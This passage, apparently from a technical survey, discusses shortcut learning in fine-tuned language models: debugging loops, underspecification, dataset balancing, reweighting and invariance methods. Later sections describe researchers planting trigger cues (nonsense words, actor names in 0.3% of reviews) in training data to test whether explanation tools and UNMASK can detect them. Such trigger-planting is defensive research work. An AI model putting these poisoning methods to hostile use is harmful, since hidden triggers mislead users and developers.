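For the input [0, 0, 1], the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. If the user labels it 0, w₃ must be 0, which makes the new weights [0, 2, 0]. With this one extra label, both models predict 2a for any input [a, a, b] in the topic.

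Khani and Ribeiro prove an upper limit on the number of such disagreements, which is one in this example. The proof assumes that anything that has not yet varied across the topic's examples does not affect the correct answer. If a fourth feature were 0 in every example so far but had a true weight of 1, both models would give it a weight of 0, because that keeps the sum of squares small. Whenever the feature equaled 1, the models would still agree, but both predictions would be too low by 1.

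### Why agreement is not proof

CoDev stops when a round adds no new examples. Khani and Ribeiro write that if GPT-3 has generated enough samples, one can assume that the two models have converged. This rule is reasonable, but two models can also agree because they share a shortcut. Khani and Ribeiro call this false agreement. As a precaution, CoDev sometimes shows users inputs on which the models agree, though less often as the rounds go on.

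Language models do make the same mistakes. When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, all 100 models were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. Some of those examples arguably had the wrong label. Others had high word overlap, and the team took these errors as further evidence that the models relied on overlap. The 100 models had the same training data, just as CoDev's local and global models both learn from the user's examples. In the battery and skin experiment, a base model trained on reviews with the same bias would probably have agreed with the local model, leaving CoDev with far fewer disagreements to work from.

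Other topics can help expose a shared shortcut. In the published version, Khani and Ribeiro imagine a world in which only bananas are yellow, so a model can recognise them by colour alone. If another user adds corn, the shortcut causes a conflict and the model has to learn something else about bananas. They think a shared shortcut would probably conflict with at least one other local model. But that depends on which topics people have added, since in this example there is no conflict unless someone adds corn.

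GPT-3 may also never write the inputs on which the models differ. Khani and Ribeiro argue that it will eventually reach every failure, but this requires a chain of possible prompts from any input in the topic to any other, and enough time to follow it, while real sessions last a few rounds. In the Ana Marsh example, a local model trained on reviews that never mention her might well disagree with the mixed rule on a hedged review that mentions her. CoDev would therefore have a better chance than AdaTest of steering towards the shortcut, but only after GPT-3 had written such a review.

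### Why passing tests cannot exclude another shortcut

The same difficulty affects any debugging method that ends with a list of passed tests, because many different models can pass the same tests. If a model passes every test, changing its answer to one untested input produces a different model that also passes them all. The developer cannot tell from the results which of the two models they have.

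Testing can show that no shortcut remains if it covers every possible input, or if enough is known about the form of the model. For example, if a model is known to be linear with three weights and it passes the three examples in the regression above, its weights must be [0, 2, 0]. But a fine-tuned language model has hundreds of millions of weights or more, and the number of texts it might receive is practically unlimited.

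In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show that ordinary training produces models that score alike and behave differently. This is evidence against the objection that the altered model is artificial and that fine-tuning would never produce it. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar accuracy on data from the training source. The mixed Marsh rule is a different case, because its shortcut improves the training score. In an underspecified procedure, a model without the shortcut would score just as well, but nothing in the procedure favours it, and details such as the random starting weights can determine which model training produces.

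D'Amour and colleagues trained a large version of BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, changing only the random seeds. On MNLI, the 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores varied far more on tests aimed at particular weaknesses, such as word overlap, negation, spelling errors and numerical reasoning.

A model's rank on one of these tests was often a poor guide to its rank on another. The models' ranking on HANS, which penalises reliance on word overlap and related cues, had a correlation of only −0.1 to 0.2 with their ranking on each of the other tests, including the one for spelling errors. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.) Some other pairs of tests were more closely related, with correlations of up to 0.5 between negation and word overlap.

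The models' gender stereotypes varied in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the models to rate how similar two sentences are, then had them rate "a doctor is walking" against the same sentence about a man and about a woman. They repeated this for many professions and measured how closely the difference between the two ratings followed the share of women in each job in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although the models were almost equally good at the task.

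A recent experiment suggests that differences in how fine-tuned models generalize can begin in pretraining. For *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, again varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world. Median accuracy was 89% on new problems of that kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on problems that mixed cities from the Americas with cities elsewhere. The task is far simpler than ordinary language, but it let Yang and Park trace the difference to how each model represented the cities before fine-tuning.

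Tests cover only the cases that a person thinks of or a generator produces. The usual evaluations of methods for removing shortcuts have a similar limit, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). They mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and removing those can push the model towards unknown ones.

Even a tester who thinks of the right cue can miss that the model relies on it. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and planted eight cues that went with the right answer, such as a coloured border. Changing one cue at a time rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still pointed to the original one. In three of five runs, a test that looked only for changed answers found no shortcut. Measuring how far each edit shifted the model's score revealed all eight.

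Every repair produces a new model, so developers need to rerun the tests that the old model passed. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, counted how many correct answers become wrong when one fine-tuned model replaces another. On QQP, fine-tuning BERT again with a new random seed changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, but 2.32% of all answers, about 930 of the 40,000 test pairs, went from right to wrong. Moving to a larger BERT improved accuracy by 0.35 points and still broke 2.82% of the answers, so it fixed about 3.17%. A small repair to an existing model may change fewer answers than training a new one, but an overall score can hide the changes in either case.

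Alavi explains how removing a real shortcut can make a model worse on particular inputs. Suppose a sentiment model adds up three pieces of evidence. The reviewer's opinion adds 2 points towards the correct label. The director's name adds or subtracts 3 points and the film's genre adds or subtracts 2, depending on whether each points to the correct label. If the name is misleading but the genre is not, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the model gets the review right. If a repair makes the model ignore genre, the genre no longer offsets part of the name's effect, so the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the model gets the same review wrong.

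Alavi found this effect in a bird classifier that relied on the background and on a watermark. Training the classifier to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. The repair was still worthwhile, because accuracy on the worst combination of cues rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. But a developer who had tested only the watermark would have seen the model get worse without knowing why.

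### What repeated rounds still achieve

These findings don't show that every debugged model still has a shortcut. Debugging can still be useful, because most developers want fewer errors rather than proof that none remain, and repeated rounds can reduce errors in the areas they cover. For example, CoDev scored 94.5% on the full set of battery and skin reviews.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence from a much longer loop. The researchers gave crowd workers ten passages of text and asked them to write sentences that either followed from a passage or did not. Workers earned a bonus for each valid sentence that fooled a RoBERTa-Large model. In each of 20 rounds, the workers wrote 550 sentences, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on everything collected so far. Other workers wrote the same number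 of sentences without seeing any model.

Wallace and colleagues compared the models on about 1,000 test sentences that researchers had written without trying to fool a particular model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was more accurate. By the twentieth round, the model trained on sentences from the repeated loop made 26% fewer errors. The workers also found it harder to fool the model as the rounds went on.

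These gains extended to sentences not written to attack the model, so the loop had done more than fix individual failures. The loop also took many rounds, which may explain why studies with only one to three rounds had found mixed results. But the model still made about three quarters as many errors as the one trained on ordinary sentences. Every test sentence was also about one of the same ten passages, so the experiment does not show how the model would do on other passages.

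## Can a balanced dataset rule shortcuts out?

Tests cannot exclude a shortcut that nobody has thought of, so a developer might clean the training data instead. If no single word predicted the label, a model would gain nothing by relying on one. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a definition, a model of how datasets become biased, and a statistical test. Other researchers dispute whether balancing a dataset can or should remove every shortcut.

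### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. For a task with two labels, this means that for every word

P(positive | the text contains the word) = 1/2

By this standard, every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. It treats "amazing", which expresses an opinion, the same as "Spielberg", a director's name. Gardner and colleagues argue that a competent reader would not classify a review from "amazing" alone, because the word also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences.

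They accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants to classify ordinary reviews, but they want data that can show whether a machine understands how people express opinions. They also admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and they use single words in most of their analysis.

### How a small bias becomes a lasting correlation

Gardner and colleagues model bias by imagining a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a certain word appears in a negative example, the writer rejects the example with probability r and draws another. They do not think people really work this way, but they consider the model a reasonable approximation of the outcome.

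Suppose the writer draws 200 texts containing the word, 100 positive and 100 negative. The writer keeps all the positive ones and, on average, 100(1 − r) of the negative ones. The positive share of the texts that remain is

100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.1, this is 100 out of 190, or 0.526. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way does not remove the correlation.

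More examples do make the correlation easier to detect. If the word occurs n times, the observed share has a variance of (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). (The paper prints this with the whole fraction squared, which is a slip. At r = 0 the printed version gives 1/(16n), but the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4n).) To test whether an observed share p̂ differs from the balanced share p₀ by more than chance would explain, Gardner and colleagues compute

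z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For two labels, p₀ is 1/2. The table shows how often a word must occur before its expected z reaches 5, a strict threshold.

| Share of examples rejected (r) | Share with the favoured label | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 225 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 9,025 |
| 1% | 50.3% | 990,025 |

An unbalanced word can therefore pass the test because it is rare. With r = 0.1 and 1,000 occurrences, the expected z is only about 1.7. If the dataset grows tenfold, the same word will probably fail, although the writers' habits have not changed.

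### Testing every word in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, an older relative of MNLI with about 549,000 training pairs. It has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. They tested all 28,000 words in its vocabulary. At a significance level of 1%, that many tests would produce about 280 false alarms, so they divided the 1% by 28,000. This puts the threshold at about z = 5. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as biased, while 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

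Far more words failed the new test than earlier analyses had suggested. Those analyses ranked words by how strongly they predicted a label, which favours extreme cases such as "nobody", a word that almost always goes with "contradiction". The new test also caught common words with slight imbalances. The words "for" and "to" scored highest for the "neutral" label (neither "follows" nor "contradiction").

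To test whether models learn these imbalances, the researchers gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, gave each label a higher probability for its high-z words than for its low-z words. The average difference was 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". For a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, a similar dataset with about a hundredth as many examples, the difference was 2.2 points for "follows".

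These shifts show that the models had learned the correlations, but one-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. A model given only the word "nobody" might reasonably favour "contradiction" and still classify a whole sentence correctly.

### Editing and filtering the data

Editing examples can remove a correlation, but only if the edits change the label at the right rate. Suppose a word goes with the positive label in a share p of the original texts. Editors leave the word in place and reverse the label with probability s. In the edited texts, its positive share is

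p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

With p = 0.526, the share becomes 0.474 if every edit reverses the label and 0.5 if half of them do. Reversing every label therefore reverses the correlation instead of removing it, so human-rewritten reviews balance a word only when combined with their originals.

Gardner and colleagues found this pattern in two sets of edited examples. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, edits to the median word changed the answer about 43% of the time, and after editing, hardly any word had a detectable correlation with the answer. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as unbalanced as the originals. The result assumes that edits to different words are independent, and the researchers concede that human editors cannot achieve this.

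Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) instead used the z-test as a filter in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Their program builds a new dataset in batches and rejects examples containing the features that most strongly predict a label in the data accepted so far. The features it checks are words, word pairs, sentence length, word overlap and the guesses of a model that is given only the second sentence.

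They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, to write replacements for the rejected examples. Its output reproduced SNLI's correlations so closely that the filter would have removed about 85% of it, so they also trained the model to avoid the biased features. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on three versions of the data. SNLI-hard leaves out test pairs that a model can label from the second sentence alone.

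| Training data | SNLI test | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original SNLI plus filtered new examples | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered SNLI plus filtered new examples | 88.1% | 82.8% |

On HANS, the test of word overlap and related cues, the best gain was 13.3 points. But both tests target cues on the filter's list, so the gains show that the filter weakened known shortcuts and give little evidence about cues it did not check.

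### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

Eisenstein objects that balance is the wrong criterion for deciding which correlations are spurious. The objection rests on a small artificial grammar in which every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how often each food receives praise:

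P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α)/4

P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α)/4

75% of the sentences about pizza are positive if α = 0.5. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" would never change the sentiment. In a city with different tastes, α could be negative, and a model that relied on "pizza" would do badly.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose reviewers use "was" nine times out of ten and "wasn't" the rest of the time. The table compares the resulting mix of sentences with a balanced one.

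| Sentence ending | Sentiment | Ordinary mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | 45% | 25% |
| wasn't disappointing | positive | 5% | 25% |
| was disappointing | negative | 45% | 25% |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 5% | 25% |

In the ordinary mix, 90% of sentences with "delicious" are positive, but in the balanced mix only 50% are, so the word alone doesn't predict the label. Yet swapping "delicious" and "disappointing" reverses the sentiment in every row of the table. A test that measured only the correlation between the adjective and the label would miss this connection.

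The ordinary mix can arise without anyone being biased, because people tend to say that good food was delicious, not that it wasn't disappointing. To balance every word, reviewers would have to negate half their adjectives, whether they liked the food or not. A larger grammar would add more conditions like this, so Eisenstein expects full balance to be extremely rare in real language.

Eisenstein therefore recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which can be told apart from words like "delicious" only with knowledge of the task. When the z-test is used to find shortcuts, it lists both kinds of word without distinguishing them. The balanced mix above would still be a good test of whether a model understands "wasn't".

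### From single words to combinations

Even a dataset with no single-word correlations can teach shortcuts based on combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show this with four training examples:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset is balanced. A model can fit it by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorises the pairs will mislabel "not very good", because that phrase contains "very good". It will also have to guess the label of "good" on its own.

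Balancing the pairs as well would block this shortcut, but "not good" and the other three pairs would then each have to be positive as often as negative. The eight examples would have contradictory labels and give no information about what any pair means. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the point to longer texts, arguing that if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn.

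Gardner and colleagues do not propose going that far. In longer texts, a dataset balanced for pairs of words could still carry information in combinations of three or more. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove every shortcut and keep enough to learn from. Their argument shows why balancing single words cannot rule shortcuts out, but it does not show that balancing is useless.

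They also describe a cycle in which dataset builders often remove examples that an existing model solves easily, and stronger models then solve what remains. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built this way, accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within about two years. The scores alone don't show whether the newer models found subtler cues or became better at the task.

### What balancing would lose, and the alternatives

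Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that removing every correlation would be undesirable even if it were possible. Readers constantly fill in what a text leaves out. In 2022, someone who asked for the name of the US president almost certainly wanted to hear "Joe Biden", although the right answer would differ for a question about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing*. Similarly, a reader can usually assume that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model needs such default assumptions when a text gives little context, and a dataset that made every answer equally likely would not teach them. The researchers make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults.

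Their first alternative is to add training examples with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor. A model could then learn that "amazing" is usually praise, and also what reverses it. This resembles the later rounds of AdaTest, which added exceptions to a rule instead of deleting the evidence for it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest letting models decline to answer or ask for more information. They gave a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods of explaining the prediction all placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. A model that can only answer "positive" or "negative" has no better option than guessing from such words. As they note, the example shows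 that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Finally, they propose replacing large-scale fine-tuning with instructions or a few examples, so that a model sees fewer of a dataset's accidental patterns. The model may still have learned shortcuts from its original training text. This approach can also hurt performance, as Llama 3's weak result on PAWS in the comparison by Michail and colleagues shows.

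### Counterfactual invariance

Instead of asking for balanced data, one can ask directly that irrelevant changes leave the model's answer alone. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write Z for something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, apart from cases with zero probability,

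f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Counterfactual edits can approximate this for a name, but nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written about the same film in another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that a developer can check on ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the label shapes the text or the text shapes the label:

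- **The label shapes the text.** A reviewer has a star rating in mind and writes to explain it. Among reviews with the same rating, the model's predictions should have the same distribution for every genre.
- **The text shapes the label.** Readers vote on whether a review is helpful. If Z and the votes are linked only because some other factor influences both, the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of Z, whatever the votes.

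Choosing the wrong condition can make a classifier less accurate. Suppose 80% of romance reviews are positive but only 40% of horror film reviews are. A perfect sentiment classifier would label those same shares positive. The condition for helpfulness votes would require it to label equal shares of both genres positive, so it would have to mislabel some reviews.

Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient. A classifier could score positive reviews of comedies 0.6 and positive reviews of dramas 0.8, but swap the two scores when a review mentions Ana Marsh. If comedies and dramas are equally common both with and without her name, the scores have the same distribution in both cases. The classifier would then meet the condition, even though adding her name would change the score of every positive review.

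Veitch and colleagues tested the conditions by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty for violating them. In one experiment, they planted a cue in Amazon clothing reviews by altering "the" and "a", then switched the cue in the test reviews. The switch changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the matching penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the mismatched one. In another experiment, BERT predicted whether a product was clothing, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made BERT more sensitive to this swap than ordinary training did.

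The matching penalty also improved accuracy when the correlation changed, though it lowered accuracy somewhat on data from the original source. But a developer has to name Z, record it for each training example and know how the label came about. The method can therefore reduce a model's reliance only on cues that someone already suspects.

### Balancing one known factor

In practice, developers often balance a dataset for one factor instead of every word. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study methods that in effect give each example the weight

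P(label) × P(factor) / P(label and factor)

The table applies this to the 100 invented film reviews from the first section, with Ana Marsh's name as the factor.

| Reviews | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh, positive | 47 | 0.52 | 24.5 |
| Marsh, negative | 3 | 8.50 | 25.5 |
| No Marsh, positive | 2 | 12.25 | 24.5 |
| No Marsh, negative | 48 | 0.53 | 25.5 |

After weighting, the name no longer predicts the label over the whole dataset, and the rule that uses only the name falls from 95% to 50% accuracy. But the mixed rule still scores 100%, as it would under any weights, while the rule that uses only opinions scores about 98%. The name still predicts the label perfectly among the ten hedged reviews, so training on the weighted data would continue to favour the shortcut.

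Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on images of handwritten digits, which a model had to classify as small or large. In most training images, the colour of a strip indicated the right answer. Balancing for the colour raised accuracy on images without this correlation from 71.7% to 88.0%, and accuracy on the worst combination of digit and colour from 38.0% to 83.6%.

The method failed when the researchers added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, but balanced only for the original factor. Accuracy on images with neither correlation was 64.7%. The method also failed when the strip's colour depended on both the factor and the digit, with accuracy close to zero on the worst group. In a text experiment on the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, balancing for a planted cue raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 9.2% to 39.9%. But the balanced model's accuracy on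 data like its training set was only 57.4%, compared with 65.8% for a model trained on data balanced only for the label.

A balanced feature can also still matter because the task requires it. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sentence pairs with high word overlap and equal numbers of each label. The model did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. When they repeated the experiment with pairs that did or did not end in "!!", accuracy hardly depended on the punctuation. High-overlap pairs can often be solved by knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", but low-overlap pairs may require knowing that northern Canada is cold, and balancing the labels does not teach a model to do both.

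Balancing may sometimes make the intended rule harder to learn. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was to use only the largest number. The table shows how many of 30 runs reached perfect accuracy on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

| Training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
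|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

Chou and Hoang suggest that the two-layer model quickly fits the examples that agree with the shortcut, after which those examples contribute little to updates and the exceptions push the model towards the real rule. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Some runs later lost the rule, and the advantage of two layers disappeared in one of the other tasks. The result is a reason not to assume that balanced data always helps, but it does not justify unbalancing the data for a language model.

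### Using differences between datasets

A developer can also leave the correlation in place and make use of differences in its strength between datasets. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested invariant risk minimisation, which trains a model on several datasets at once and adds a penalty if adjusting the model's outputs would lower the loss on any one of them. The penalty discourages the model from relying on cues whose strength varies between the datasets. The developer does not have to label the cue in each example.

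They tested nine combinations by planting cues in three text datasets in each of three ways, based on the causal categories of Veitch and colleagues. The method beat ordinary training in all nine when the correlation was reversed in the test data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data with the original correlation.

The gains were less clear with actors' names in film reviews. In one training set, the researchers added "Morgan Freeman" only to positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" only to negative ones. In the other, the added name matched the label 85% of the time.

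| Test reviews | Ordinary training | Invariant training, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The group gap fell from 29.6 points to 5.5, but the model became less accurate on reviews without an added name. Grunenwald and colleagues also caution that opposite effects in positive and negative reviews may hide some of the remaining reliance on names. They trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning. If the names had agreed with the label equally often in both training sets, the method could not have distinguished them from real evidence.

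## Searching for unknown shortcuts: planted cues and UNMASK

A developer can balance a dataset for a factor only if they know what it is. Several tools are meant to find such factors, but when a tool finds nothing in an ordinary model, either the model has no shortcut or the tool missed it. Researchers therefore test the tools on models in which they have planted shortcuts.

### How to plant a cue and check it

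Filippova and Ebert planted two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", in SST-2. If a sentence contains both, its label is negative when "zeroa" comes first and positive when "onea" does. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is therefore labeled negative. Other sentences contain only one of the two words and keep their original label, so neither word alone predicts the label.

The planted examples make the training set 20% larger. To confirm that a model has learned the cue, Filippova and Ebert test it on sentences whose labels depend only on the cue. A model fine-tuned on the mixed data should score close to 100%, and one fine-tuned on the original data should score about 50%, which shows that nothing else in the sentences predicts the label. Across nine combinations of dataset and cue, BERT averaged 99.9% with the planted data and 50% without it. Planting the cues lowered its average accuracy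 on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 points, so someone checking only that accuracy would hardly have noticed a problem.

They also planted two other types of cue. One was a single word that determines the label, and the other was a word that determines the label only if a second special word appears in the same text.

### Which methods ranked the cue first

Filippova and Ebert then applied four methods that score each word's influence on a prediction:

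- The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word.
- Gradient times input multiplies that response by the word's own numbers.
- Integrated gradients averages the responses along a path from a blank text to the real one.
- LIME, described earlier, masks words and fits a simple model to the results.

When a cue has two words, precision is the share of them that a method ranks in its top two. The table gives precision for BERT, first on SST-2 and then on the longer IMDb reviews. Each method has settings that worked fairly well overall.

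| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 99% / 99% | 99% / 87% | 100% / 96% |
| Gradient times input | 29% / 59% | 58% / 35% | 31% / 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% / 99% | 58% / 62% | 71% / 61% |
| LIME | 98% / 99% | 88% / 77% | 77% / 71% |

The plain gradient, which other researchers had dismissed as too simple, did best. But on an LSTM, its precision on two-word cues was only 50 to 56%, about what a method would score if it always found only one of the two words. Gradient times input, the weakest method on BERT, found all the single-word cues in the LSTM.

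Small choices mattered as much as the method. The gradient for each word is a list of hundreds of numbers, which the table combines by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Averaging them instead lets positive and negative numbers cancel, and this reduced precision on BERT to between 34% and 46%. Filippova and Ebert think this explains why another team, using averages, had found single-word cues in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time.

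A developer could use such a test to choose a method for one model and one type of cue, but that method may not suit another model or type of cue. All four methods also score individual words, and Filippova and Ebert point out that even a simple rule about grammar and position would be hard for a person to spot from a dozen highlighted texts.

### How rare a harmful cue can be

The nonsense words appeared in a large share of the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted cues closer to the Spielberg case. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, then trained GPT-2 on about 25,000 reviews.

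With names planted in 0.3% of the reviews (about 75), GPT-2 correctly labelled 84% of positive test reviews that kept their original actor, but only 54% when the "negative" actor replaced the original. For negative reviews, substituting the "positive" actor lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. With names planted in 1% of the reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review whose planted name was associated with the opposite label. Even at 0.1%, a name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

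Eshuijs and colleagues cut each review to two sentences around a name, which left little other evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so the effect could be smaller in full-length reviews. Still, the experiment shows that a search must be able to find cues that occur in only a few dozen training examples.

### When the user does not know what to look for

In the test with nonsense words, the researchers knew which words to check and examined only texts that contained them. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut has neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied that situation with image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on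 the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of the predictions to that class.

They compared three kinds of explanation. Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Concept scores measure how much the prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. Influence rankings list the training images that affected the prediction most.

Heat maps highlighted the tag both in models that relied on it and in models that did not. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the heat map and the tag's outline, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for models with the shortcut and from 0.46 to 0.61 for models without it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes, but only when the user had thought to supply them as concepts.

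Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants learned in advance which cues might be a problem. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
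|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people somewhat more doubtful of the shortcut model, but only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. People shown influence rankings gave the same middling answer for every model.

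The explanations may contain more information than people can use. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a second classifier. They trained 200 models on images of simple shapes, 100 with a planted cue and 100 without it. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

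When the cue was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right on 80% of heat maps and 89% of influence rankings, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 84% for heat maps and 94% for influence rankings when the image had no square but belonged to the class paired with the square during training.

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a shortcut, but in a form people cannot see. However, their classifier learned from 70 models with exactly the cue it later had to detect, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The result shows that a signal exists, but not that anyone could find it without them.

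### UNMASK: from a proposed pattern to a tested one

UNMASK, the tool that Ravuru and Srivastava built, does not depend on a person to spot a suspicious word. A language model proposes patterns, and a program tests them. On MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words. This produced 625 candidates.
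2. The software removed duplicates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After a further merging of similar patterns, 172 remained.
3. The software ran every pattern on the examples and tested whether it went with a label more often than chance would explain, with a correction for the number of tests. It repeated the test on a separate 30% of the examples and kept only patterns that passed both times. From these it selected ten, scoring them on strength, frequency and how often the associated label was right.
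4. It then turned to the fine-tuned classifier. Among examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, the classifier had to choose the associated label more often than it did when the pattern was absent.
5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the new label without seeing the old one.

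For each edited example, the effect is

Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text)

If removing a negation lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.90 to 0.80, Δp is −0.10. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut the model relies on if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

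A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But an edit can remove the pattern the code looks for and still leave the cue in place. In one example, the second sentence denied that Nepal's temples take the pagoda form, on the grounds that "no one knows" how to build them. GPT-4o changed it to say they "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown". The code for negation lists "no" and "can't" but not "cannot", so it recorded the negation as gone. A classifier that relies on negation in general could have reacted to "cannot" in the same way, which would make the measured effect too small.

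The edit also removed four overlapping patterns at once, as UNMASK does by default. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δp therefore measures the effect of the whole edit, which may be larger than the effect of any one pattern.

### What UNMASK found in sentence pairs

The verdicts given earlier (nine of the ten selected patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa) were the same in all three training runs. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

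| Pattern | Associated label | Average change in BERT | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | −15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | −11.1 | yes | yes |
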